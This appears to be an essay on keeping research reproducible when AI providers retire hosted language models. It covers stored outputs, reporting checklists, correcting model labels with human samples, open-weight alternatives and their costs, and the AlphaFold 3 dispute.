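In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies" when it retires a model, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Anthropic has retired eight models from its API since the promise. In February 2026 it made a partial exception for one of them, Claude Opus 3, which it kept open to paying users of the Claude app and to API users who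 applied.

Stored weights keep later access possible, but they don't help a second team that can't send requests to the model. The obstacle is the running cost, which Dong and colleagues note grows with the number of models a provider serves.

Running an old model occasionally would cost much less than keeping it permanently available. If a provider loaded the model for one week a year and ran all the requests researchers had saved up, it would need the hardware for about 2% of the time. Researchers would also need a way to confirm that it was the same model. A provider could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file, when it releases a model. An auditor could later check that the stored file gives the same code, without the provider having to publish the weights.

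### Stored inputs and outputs

Saved outputs remain usable whatever the provider does, but they cover only the prompts the team has already run. If the newspaper team saves its articles, prompts and raw answers, others can try another rule for handling refusals or compare the labels with their own reading of the articles. Sarkar's recheck of the model rankings required only saved outputs.

Storage is rarely a problem, since 10,000 articles of about 1,000 tokens each take up roughly 40 megabytes. If copyright prevents the team from publishing the articles, the team can publish their identifiers with the labels so that anyone with access to the newspapers can rebuild the dataset.

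The team should keep the archive on its own systems or in a public repository. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools and for reusable prompts that customers had stored on its servers.

A team can also test a model's consistency while the model is still available. Before GPT-4o shuts down in January 2027, the newspaper team could have it label 500 random articles ten times with each of three versions of the prompt. The 15,000 requests would cost about $38 at the earlier price. Later readers could see how much the labels varied between runs and between versions of the prompt.

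### Reporting checklists

GUIDE-LLM, the checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published for behavioural science in 2026, covers most of what a second team needs to know to repeat a study. Researchers who use it report the model's name and version, the date of access, the platform, the settings and the prompts. TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025) is a longer checklist for medical research, with 19 main items and 50 subitems covering a paper from title to discussion.

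Dong and colleagues compared GUIDE-LLM and three checklists used by AI conferences with what a reader needs once a provider retires a model. The checklist from AAAI, a large AI conference, had no item for the model's version. None of the four asked whether the provider had scheduled the model for retirement, or how others could check the work afterwards. Dong and colleagues propose four items for hosted models:

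- **Access:** the platform, endpoint and API version, and whether the model had memory, web search or other tools.
- **Deprecation status:** whether the provider still serves the model, any retirement date, and when the authors checked.
- **Plan for after retirement:** published raw outputs, a named open-weight substitute with its results, or a statement that exact replication will be impossible.
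- **Use and cost:** the number of requests and tokens, and the approximate price.

The plan for after a model's retirement is the most useful addition, but authors can satisfy it by admitting that nobody will be able to repeat their work. This warns readers but does not make the study easier to check. Dong and colleagues also worry that reporting costs could count against poorer laboratories, so they want reviewers to treat the items as reporting requirements, not grounds for rejection.

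Ko and colleagues (2025) checked studies in leading medical journals against MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for reporting a model's accuracy. Nearly all the studies named the model and version, but few explained how they had handled random variation in its answers. Wolfrath and colleagues cite this work when they describe adherence as inconsistent. They want journals to require exact version strings, and preprint servers to add a searchable field for the model version and query date. Yet they offer the code for their own study only on request.

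Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a reproducibility checklist at language-processing conferences and found that authors reported more details, such as training settings, after its introduction. Other changes in the field may have contributed to the increase, and a completed checklist does not show that the code runs. Snapshot reporting has remained low in a field that has used such checklists since 2020, so a general reminder to describe the model is probably not enough. A mandatory question that accepts only a dated identifier, with an exception for products that have none, would be harder to answer vaguely.

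### Correcting the model's labels

Pinning and reporting can make a measurement repeatable even when it is wrong. To correct it, the team needs a more accurate measurement of some of the same articles, usually from human readers.

Let *f_i* be the model's label for article *i*, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. Let *y_i* be the label a careful reader would give. The team wants the average of *y* over all *N* articles. For every article, *y_i* equals *f_i* plus the difference between the two labels, so

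average of y = average of f + average of (y − f)

The team already knows the average of *f*, because the model has labelled everything. It can estimate the average difference from a random sample of *n* articles that people have also labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ_sample (y_i − f_i)

Suppose the model calls 30% of the 10,000 articles hostile, and readers label a random 500. They overrule the model on 50 of these, changing 35 from hostile to not hostile and 15 the other way. The average difference is (15 − 35) / 500 = −0.04, and the estimate is

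0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26

Now suppose the provider retires the model and its successor calls only 22% of the articles hostile. Comparing the successor with the same 500 hand labels gives an average difference of +0.04, so

0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26

Without the correction, the change of model would look like an eight-point disagreement about the newspapers. Real estimates would rarely match exactly, because the sample misses some of each model's errors. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an unrepresentative sample of 500 would push both estimates in the same direction.

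The correction works even if the provider changed the model halfway through the job, provided the hand-labelled sample is drawn from all the articles. The formula uses whatever labels the service returned, so it doesn't matter how many models produced them. To handle refusals, the team can record every refused article as "not hostile", keep those articles in the sample and let the readers' labels correct the mistakes.

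Survey statisticians have long used estimators of this kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to a wide range of statistics calculated from machine-learning predictions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for social scientists who use model labels in regressions. It replaces each label with

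f_i + (R_i / π_i) × (y_i − f_i)

where *R_i* is 1 if a person labelled the article and 0 otherwise, and *π_i* is the chance that the team would select it. In the example, *π_i* is 0.05, so each difference in the sample counts 20 times. Since *R_i* / *π_i* averages 1 over repeated samples, the corrected label averages *y_i* however bad the model is. The team can therefore sample refused or difficult articles more heavily, as long as it chooses at random and records the chances.

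### Precision and cost

The standard error depends mainly on how often people overrule the model. In the example, the variance of the differences is 50/500 − 0.04² = 0.0984, so the standard error is

√(0.0984 / 500) ≈ 0.014

and the 95% margin is about 2.7 percentage points. If the team had treated the model's labels as correct, it would have reported 30% with a margin of 0.9 points. That looks more precise, but the range excludes the better estimate of 26%.

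The 500 hand labels alone would have given a margin of 3.8 points. Reducing it to 2.7 by hand would have required about 980 labels, so the model's 10,000 labels replaced only about 480 hand labels. A better model would save much more work. If people overruled it on 2% of articles, with errors equally common in both directions, matching the corrected estimate by hand would take about 4,800 labels.

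Hand labels usually cost more than the model's labels. At two minutes per article, two people would need a combined 33 hours or so to read all 500 independently. At $20 an hour, that comes to roughly $670, compared with about $25 for the model. But the team can still use the hand labels to test every later model after this one is gone.

Measuring a trend takes more hand labels than measuring a level. In the earlier example of a false trend, 20% of articles were hostile in both halves of the decade, but the model's rate rose from 20% to 24%. A single correction for the whole decade would subtract two points from both halves and leave the false rise in place, so the team has to correct each half separately. With 250 hand labels in each half, it would find no rise on average, but the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so it would also miss most real rises of four points. Detecting such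 a rise 80% of the time would take about 1,900 hand labels.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their labelling experiments. Common correction methods produced fewer false differences but missed more real ones, so they did little to reduce the total number of wrong conclusions. This is a good reason to collect enough hand labels rather than skip the correction, because readers can see from a wide margin that the evidence is weak, while an uncorrected result can look certain even when it is wrong.

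The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the readers count a neutral report of a hostile speech as hostile, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistake. At least two people should label each article without seeing the model's answer or, where possible, the date. The team should report how often the labellers disagree. Where no person can supply the correct answer, as when a model predicts how people would respond to a survey question that was never asked, researchers need another way to establish it.

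### Which measure addresses which failure

For a study that uses a model to measure something else, such as newspaper coverage, the most useful measures come first:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random hand labels with correction | Wrong labels, drift and a change of model | Biased readers and wide margins |
| Stored inputs and outputs | Mistakes in the analysis, even after retirement | No answers to new questions |
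| Pinning | A moving alias during the study or soon after | Filter changes, rerouting and retirement |
| Full reporting | Uncertainty about what the team did | Any fault in what it did |
| Weights preserved without access | Permanent loss of the model | Outsiders still cannot run it |

The order changes when a study is about the model itself. Human labels can correct a biased automatic score, but they can't show how a retired model would have answered other questions. A team that wants to know how often GPT-4o misleads its users should pin the snapshot and save many repeated answers before the shutdown.

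## Tests of open models as replacements

GPT-4o's shutdown would matter much less to the newspaper team if an open-weight model could label its articles equally well. Several open-weight models already score higher than GPT-4o on an index of general ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results. The last GPT-4o snapshot scores 129, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141, and Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scores 152. A high score does not show that a model can recognise hostility, so comparisons on research tasks are better evidence.

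### Labelling and clinical tests

Many of these comparisons come from medicine, because privacy rules often keep hospitals from sending patient records to an outside company. In 2025 Sebastian Nowak and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on extracting findings from 3,927 English-language chest X-ray reports. The best, Mistral Large, had an average F1 score of 92.6%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. Both 95% intervals were about eight points wide, so the test could have missed a small difference. The University of Bonn (2025) announced that the team had published its code under an open licence. Wolfrath and colleagues cite this study and one by Sandmann and colleagues (2025) on clinical decisions as evidence that open-weight models can compete with closed ones on some medical tasks.

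Llama 3.1 scored 92.2% with 70 billion weights and 90.3% with 405 billion, so the larger model did not do better. Nowak's team also trained models on labelled German reports. With 1,000 training reports, the best open-weight language model scored 94.3% and the much smaller BERT scored 86.7%. With 2,000 or more, the team no longer found a relevant difference between the two. A laboratory with enough labelled examples may therefore not need a large language model.

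Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reach a similar conclusion for political texts. In their tests, RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, still beat much larger models on many labelling tasks. Among newer models, those with 20 to 40 billion weights often offered the best balance of performance and cost, and increasing the size to at least 70 billion often brought no improvement. On one task involving political advertising, the open-weight model Gemma 4 was very consistent but not very accurate, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs.

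Results on clinical work are more mixed. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, used patient records from ten Chinese hospitals. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used 40 cases, each of a different disease. Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, had models rewrite 60 fictional reports in plain language.

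| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from 47 admission notes (Yang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1: 64% | GPT-4o with reasoning: 64% |
| 300 answers extracted from discharge summaries (Yang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1: 97.7% | GPT-4o with reasoning: 97.7% |
| Diagnosis of 40 rare diseases | DeepSeek-V3.2: 67.5% | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90% each |
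| Rewritten reports with a potentially harmful error, out of 60 (Proff and colleagues) | Llama 3 70B: 5; Mixtral 8x22B: 6 | GPT-4o: 0 |

The tie on diagnosis is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because each score is based on 47 cases and has a margin of error of about 14 points. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so their results show what the model can do but not how well a copy on a hospital's computers would perform.

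Proff and colleagues show that the choice of measure can determine whether Llama looks like a good replacement for GPT-4o. Their 21 lay readers rated the reports from Llama almost as easy to understand as those from GPT-4o, at 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. But two radiologists found harmful errors in Llama's reports, such as a wrong diagnosis. They found none in 60 reports from GPT-4o, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

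*DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* found no significant difference between the two models' final diagnoses, which were right in 35% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for GPT-4. The gap was wider for their lists of possible diagnoses, which included the right answer in 48% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 64% for GPT-4. This second result would matter more to a doctor who uses the model for suggestions.

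Other tests favour open-weight models more clearly. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, experts rated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 almost equally for clinical decisions, at 4.19 and 4.15. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* tested models on 1,933 radiology cases, and GPT-4o came first with Llama 3 70B close behind. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* reviewed 283 comparisons between DeepSeek and other language models. DeepSeek did better in 44.5% and worse in 25.8%, with no clear winner in the rest. The review rated two-thirds of its evidence as low quality, so this count is not a reliable ranking.

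Nearly all these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and both open and closed models have improved since. The results support replacing closed models with open ones for extracting facts and for many labelling tasks, but much less so for diagnosis, especially of rare diseases.

### The gap at the frontier

The best open-weight models still trail the best public closed ones by some months on the hardest tasks. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly.

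It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's general estimate has risen slightly since October 2025, when it was around three months. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on a widely used index, but Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 60. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which capabilities are being compared. These estimates also leave out unreleased models, such as the Anthropic model that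 Physical Superintelligence used to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

A small gap on labelling is compatible with a large gap on hard reasoning. Part of the reason is that labelling has a low ceiling. If two careful readers agree on 90% of articles, a more capable model has little room to show its advantage. Long tasks also multiply small differences. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 99% of the time and an open-weight one 95%. On a single label, they differ by four points. On an analysis with 20 steps, where any mistake ruins the result, their success rates are

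0.99^20 ≈ 82%

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

This exaggerates the gap if the models can catch and correct some of their own mistakes. But it shows why a team should not choose a model for long research tasks based on its labelling score, or pay for the strongest closed model just to label articles.

### Hardware and compression

A model's weights have to fit in memory while it runs. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes (GB). The table also shows the memory needed at four bits (half a byte) per weight.

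| Number of weights | Memory at two bytes | 80 GB GPUs needed at two bytes | Memory at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB |
| 31 billion | 62 GB | 1 | 15.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (2 TB) | 25 | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB (5.6 TB) | 70 | 1,400 GB |

These are minimum figures, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. The last row is the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different weights.

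Whether researchers can run an open model themselves therefore depends on its size. Anyone with a good desktop computer can run the model in the first row, but few universities could set aside 70 GPUs for the one in the last. Most researchers would have to use that model through a hosting company or a public service.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds the weights, usually in small groups that each have their own scale. This saves about three-quarters of the memory that 16-bit weights need. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* ran three open-weight models, two of them with 70 billion weights, on a single workstation using software that can quantise models.

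Rounding the weights also changes the scores the model gives to possible tokens, so a compressed model can answer differently from the original. Nowak's team used four-bit compression when training models on German reports, and the models still scored above 94%, so compression doesn't necessarily make a model unsuitable for this kind of work. But for reproducibility, the compressed file is a separate version, so a paper that names "Llama 3 70B" without stating the compression leaves out information another team needs to repeat the work.

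Renting GPUs to run models of moderate size is cheap. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera paid between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. At those rates, the 90 GPU-hours that Dong and colleagues needed to process 74,029 papers would cost between $45 and $135, though a GPU with enough memory for their 31-billion-weight model may cost more. The 10,000 newspaper articles would need only a fraction of that time, so the cost of computing is not a good reason to choose GPT-4o for this job, but the time needed to set up the software may be.

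### Open weights and open training data

The newspaper team can repeat its labels with a downloaded model, but it needs a fully open model to find out where the model learned to make them. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from Switzerland's national AI initiative, are both fully open. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call the OLMo models the only notable exception to the secrecy about how language models are trained. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists both OLMo and Apertus among the models available to researchers.

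If another research group had published hostility ratings for some of the same articles, a model trained on those ratings might simply be repeating them. With a fully open model, the newspaper team could search the training data for the articles and ratings. The team could also check whether the data contained far fewer older newspapers than recent ones, which might make the model's errors change over the decade.

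Researchers can run a stronger test when a model's training code is public, not just its weights. They can train two small versions of the model, one with a certain source in the training data and one without, and compare them. If only the first classifies a particular phrase as hostile, the source is probably the cause.

This extra information does not make a fully open model more accurate, and the training data of the strongest open-weight models is generally secret. A team studying newspapers may reasonably prefer the model that makes fewer mistakes on articles the team has labelled by hand, while a team studying how language models learn political attitudes has a much better reason to accept a weaker but fully open one.

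### Licences and delisting

Open-weight models can also become harder to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove models. Existing copies keep working, but a second team may struggle to find one. Stoltz and colleagues note that companies own all the main model repositories, and suggest Zenodo, which CERN runs, as a non-profit alternative. Wolfrath and colleagues want researchers to archive the weights alongside the paper when a result must stay reproducible for a long time. This is practical for a 16 GB model but much harder for one of several terabytes.

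Licences vary even between models from one company. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as having restrictions on use and the later Kimi K2.6 as having none. Before archiving a copy, a team has to check that the licence permits sharing the weights and, if a company is involved in the project, commercial work.

Open weights do not guarantee identical results either, since the answers can still vary with the chips and serving software.

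### AlphaFold 3 and its open copies

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known case of scientists trying to replace a closed scientific model. It predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, DNA and RNA, which makes it useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code or weights. Scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial work, with limits on which small molecules and chemical modifications they could enter. They also could not run it on large batches.

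Within an hour, structural biologists were emailing each other in protest. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* quotes Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, as saying of the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*.

*Nature* replied that it considers possible biological risks when making decisions about sharing code, and that authors can provide alternatives such as pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in ordinary language. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter's objection that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. DeepMind also had a commercial reason. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which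 reprints part of *Nature*'s report, says the company saw the website as a way to balance research access with its commercial interests.

DeepMind soon promised to release the model within six months, and published the code on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told other scientists to expect approval in two or three days. AlphaFold 3 is therefore not an open-weight model in the usual sense, though an approved academic can now run it without DeepMind's servers. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) shows that even then, AlphaFold 3 could rank a different structure first when run with the same seed on a different type of chip.

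By then, other groups were building copies from the published description. Boltz-1 appeared as a preprint on 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind released its code. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the dispute over AlphaFold 3 spurred the development of Boltz-1. Boltz-1's licence allows commercial use, which matters to drug companies because they cannot use AlphaFold 3. Another copy, Chai-1, came out the same year.

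The open copies of AlphaFold 3 came close to it but mostly did not match it. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, written by the model's developers, reports a slight overall lead for AlphaFold 3, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. The differences in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were within the margin of error. The developers also checked whether the predicted structures were physically plausible. AlphaFold 3 passed in about 58% of cases, Boltz-1 in 43% and Chai-1 in 27%. A modified version of Boltz-1, called Boltz-1x, passed in 97%.

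Independent tests found a clearer gap on immune proteins, which are important for many drugs. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* generated 100 structures per case with each model, and AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and T-cell receptors.

Sources disagree about whether Boltz-2, released in June 2025, predicts structures as accurately as AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes it as notably better on recent structures, including antibodies. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* rates it slightly below AlphaFold 3, which also predicted structures better in the antiviral benchmark. AlphaFold 3 is probably slightly better at predicting structures overall. But Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein,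 which AlphaFold 3 cannot, so some drug researchers would prefer Boltz-2 even if they could use either model.

In 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more advanced successor to AlphaFold 3 but did not disclose how it works, which could prevent scientists from copying it. AlphaFold 3's developers had published its design, and biologists could train copies such as Boltz on a public database of protein structures. Outsiders can still try to match the new system's results, but they have to find their own method. Most closed language models also have secret designs and training data, so the success of Boltz is not good evidence that scientists could quickly rebuild GPT-4o.

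### An open baseline for every closed model

Several researchers recommend using an open model even when a study needs a closed one. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and test the whole procedure on their own data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest running several open-weight models first, then adding a closed one if money remains. Dong and colleagues' checklist includes the option of naming an open-weight substitute.

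For the newspaper study, the baseline would be cheap. The team could label the same 10,000 articles with GPT-4o and Gemma 4, then compare both with its 500 hand-labelled articles. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of those articles, and their accuracy is the same. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.028

so the team could rule out a loss of more than about three points from using Gemma. It could then make Gemma its main instrument and avoid the deadline.

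A slightly worse open-weight model may be good enough if the team corrects its labels. In the earlier example, human readers overruled GPT-4o on 50 of the 500 articles. If they overruled Gemma on 60, with the same average error, the team would need about 600 hand labels instead of 500 for an equally precise estimate. The extra 100 would cost about $130 at the earlier wage, which is little to pay for a study that others can rerun as long as they have a copy of the weights.

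Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining labels from several open-weight models recovered much of the precision lost in the correction. This works only if the models make mistakes on different articles. If they all mislabel the same ones, the team might as well use only the best model.

A comparison with an open baseline can be unfair, because a team that favours a closed model may spend weeks on its prompt and a few minutes on the baseline's. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a type of equation faster than standard methods. It found that 60 of them had understated how well the standard methods performed. A useful rule would therefore require authors to report how they set up the open model and to test both models on the same hand-labelled sample.

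The advice to include an open-model baseline fits some studies poorly. Testing Gemma doesn't show how often ChatGPT misleads its users, though it may show whether the problem is common. An open-weight model may fail to find a difficult proof, and readers can check a successful proof whichever model produced it, so requiring a baseline would cost money without making the result more reliable. It would be sensible to expect a baseline wherever a closed model serves as a measuring instrument, and to let authors explain why other studies don't need one.

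### Who would pay for competitive open models

As Spirling warned in 2023, researchers can keep the models they have downloaded but depend on others for better ones. Companies built nearly all the strongest open-weight models and can stop releasing new ones. Meta became known for its open-weight Llama models, but Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. The same list includes API-only models from Alibaba, another major supplier of open weights.

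The cost of the final training run may be within reach of governments. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model scoring only slightly below GPT-5 on its index, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, this would take

5.8 × 10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 4 million GPU-hours

or about $8 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments could cost several times more, and the funder would have to pay again every few months to stay close to the frontier. A university cannot do this alone, but a national programme or a group of countries could.

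Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that academic and government institutions produce most AI models built for science, while industry dominates general-purpose ones. Some of the scientific models are small. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million weights, outperformed one with 40 billion. At two bytes per weight, GPN-Star takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 80 GB for the larger model, so almost any laboratory could store and run it.

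Funders do not have to keep up with the most advanced models for routine labelling. The newspaper team needs a model that recognises hostility about as well as GPT-4o, and a suitable one will still do so after a company releases something stronger. Paying for archives, shared GPUs and hand-labelled test sets would probably help such studies more than training another large model. Researchers who need the strongest reasoning would still depend on companies, unless public funders were willing to keep paying for new models.
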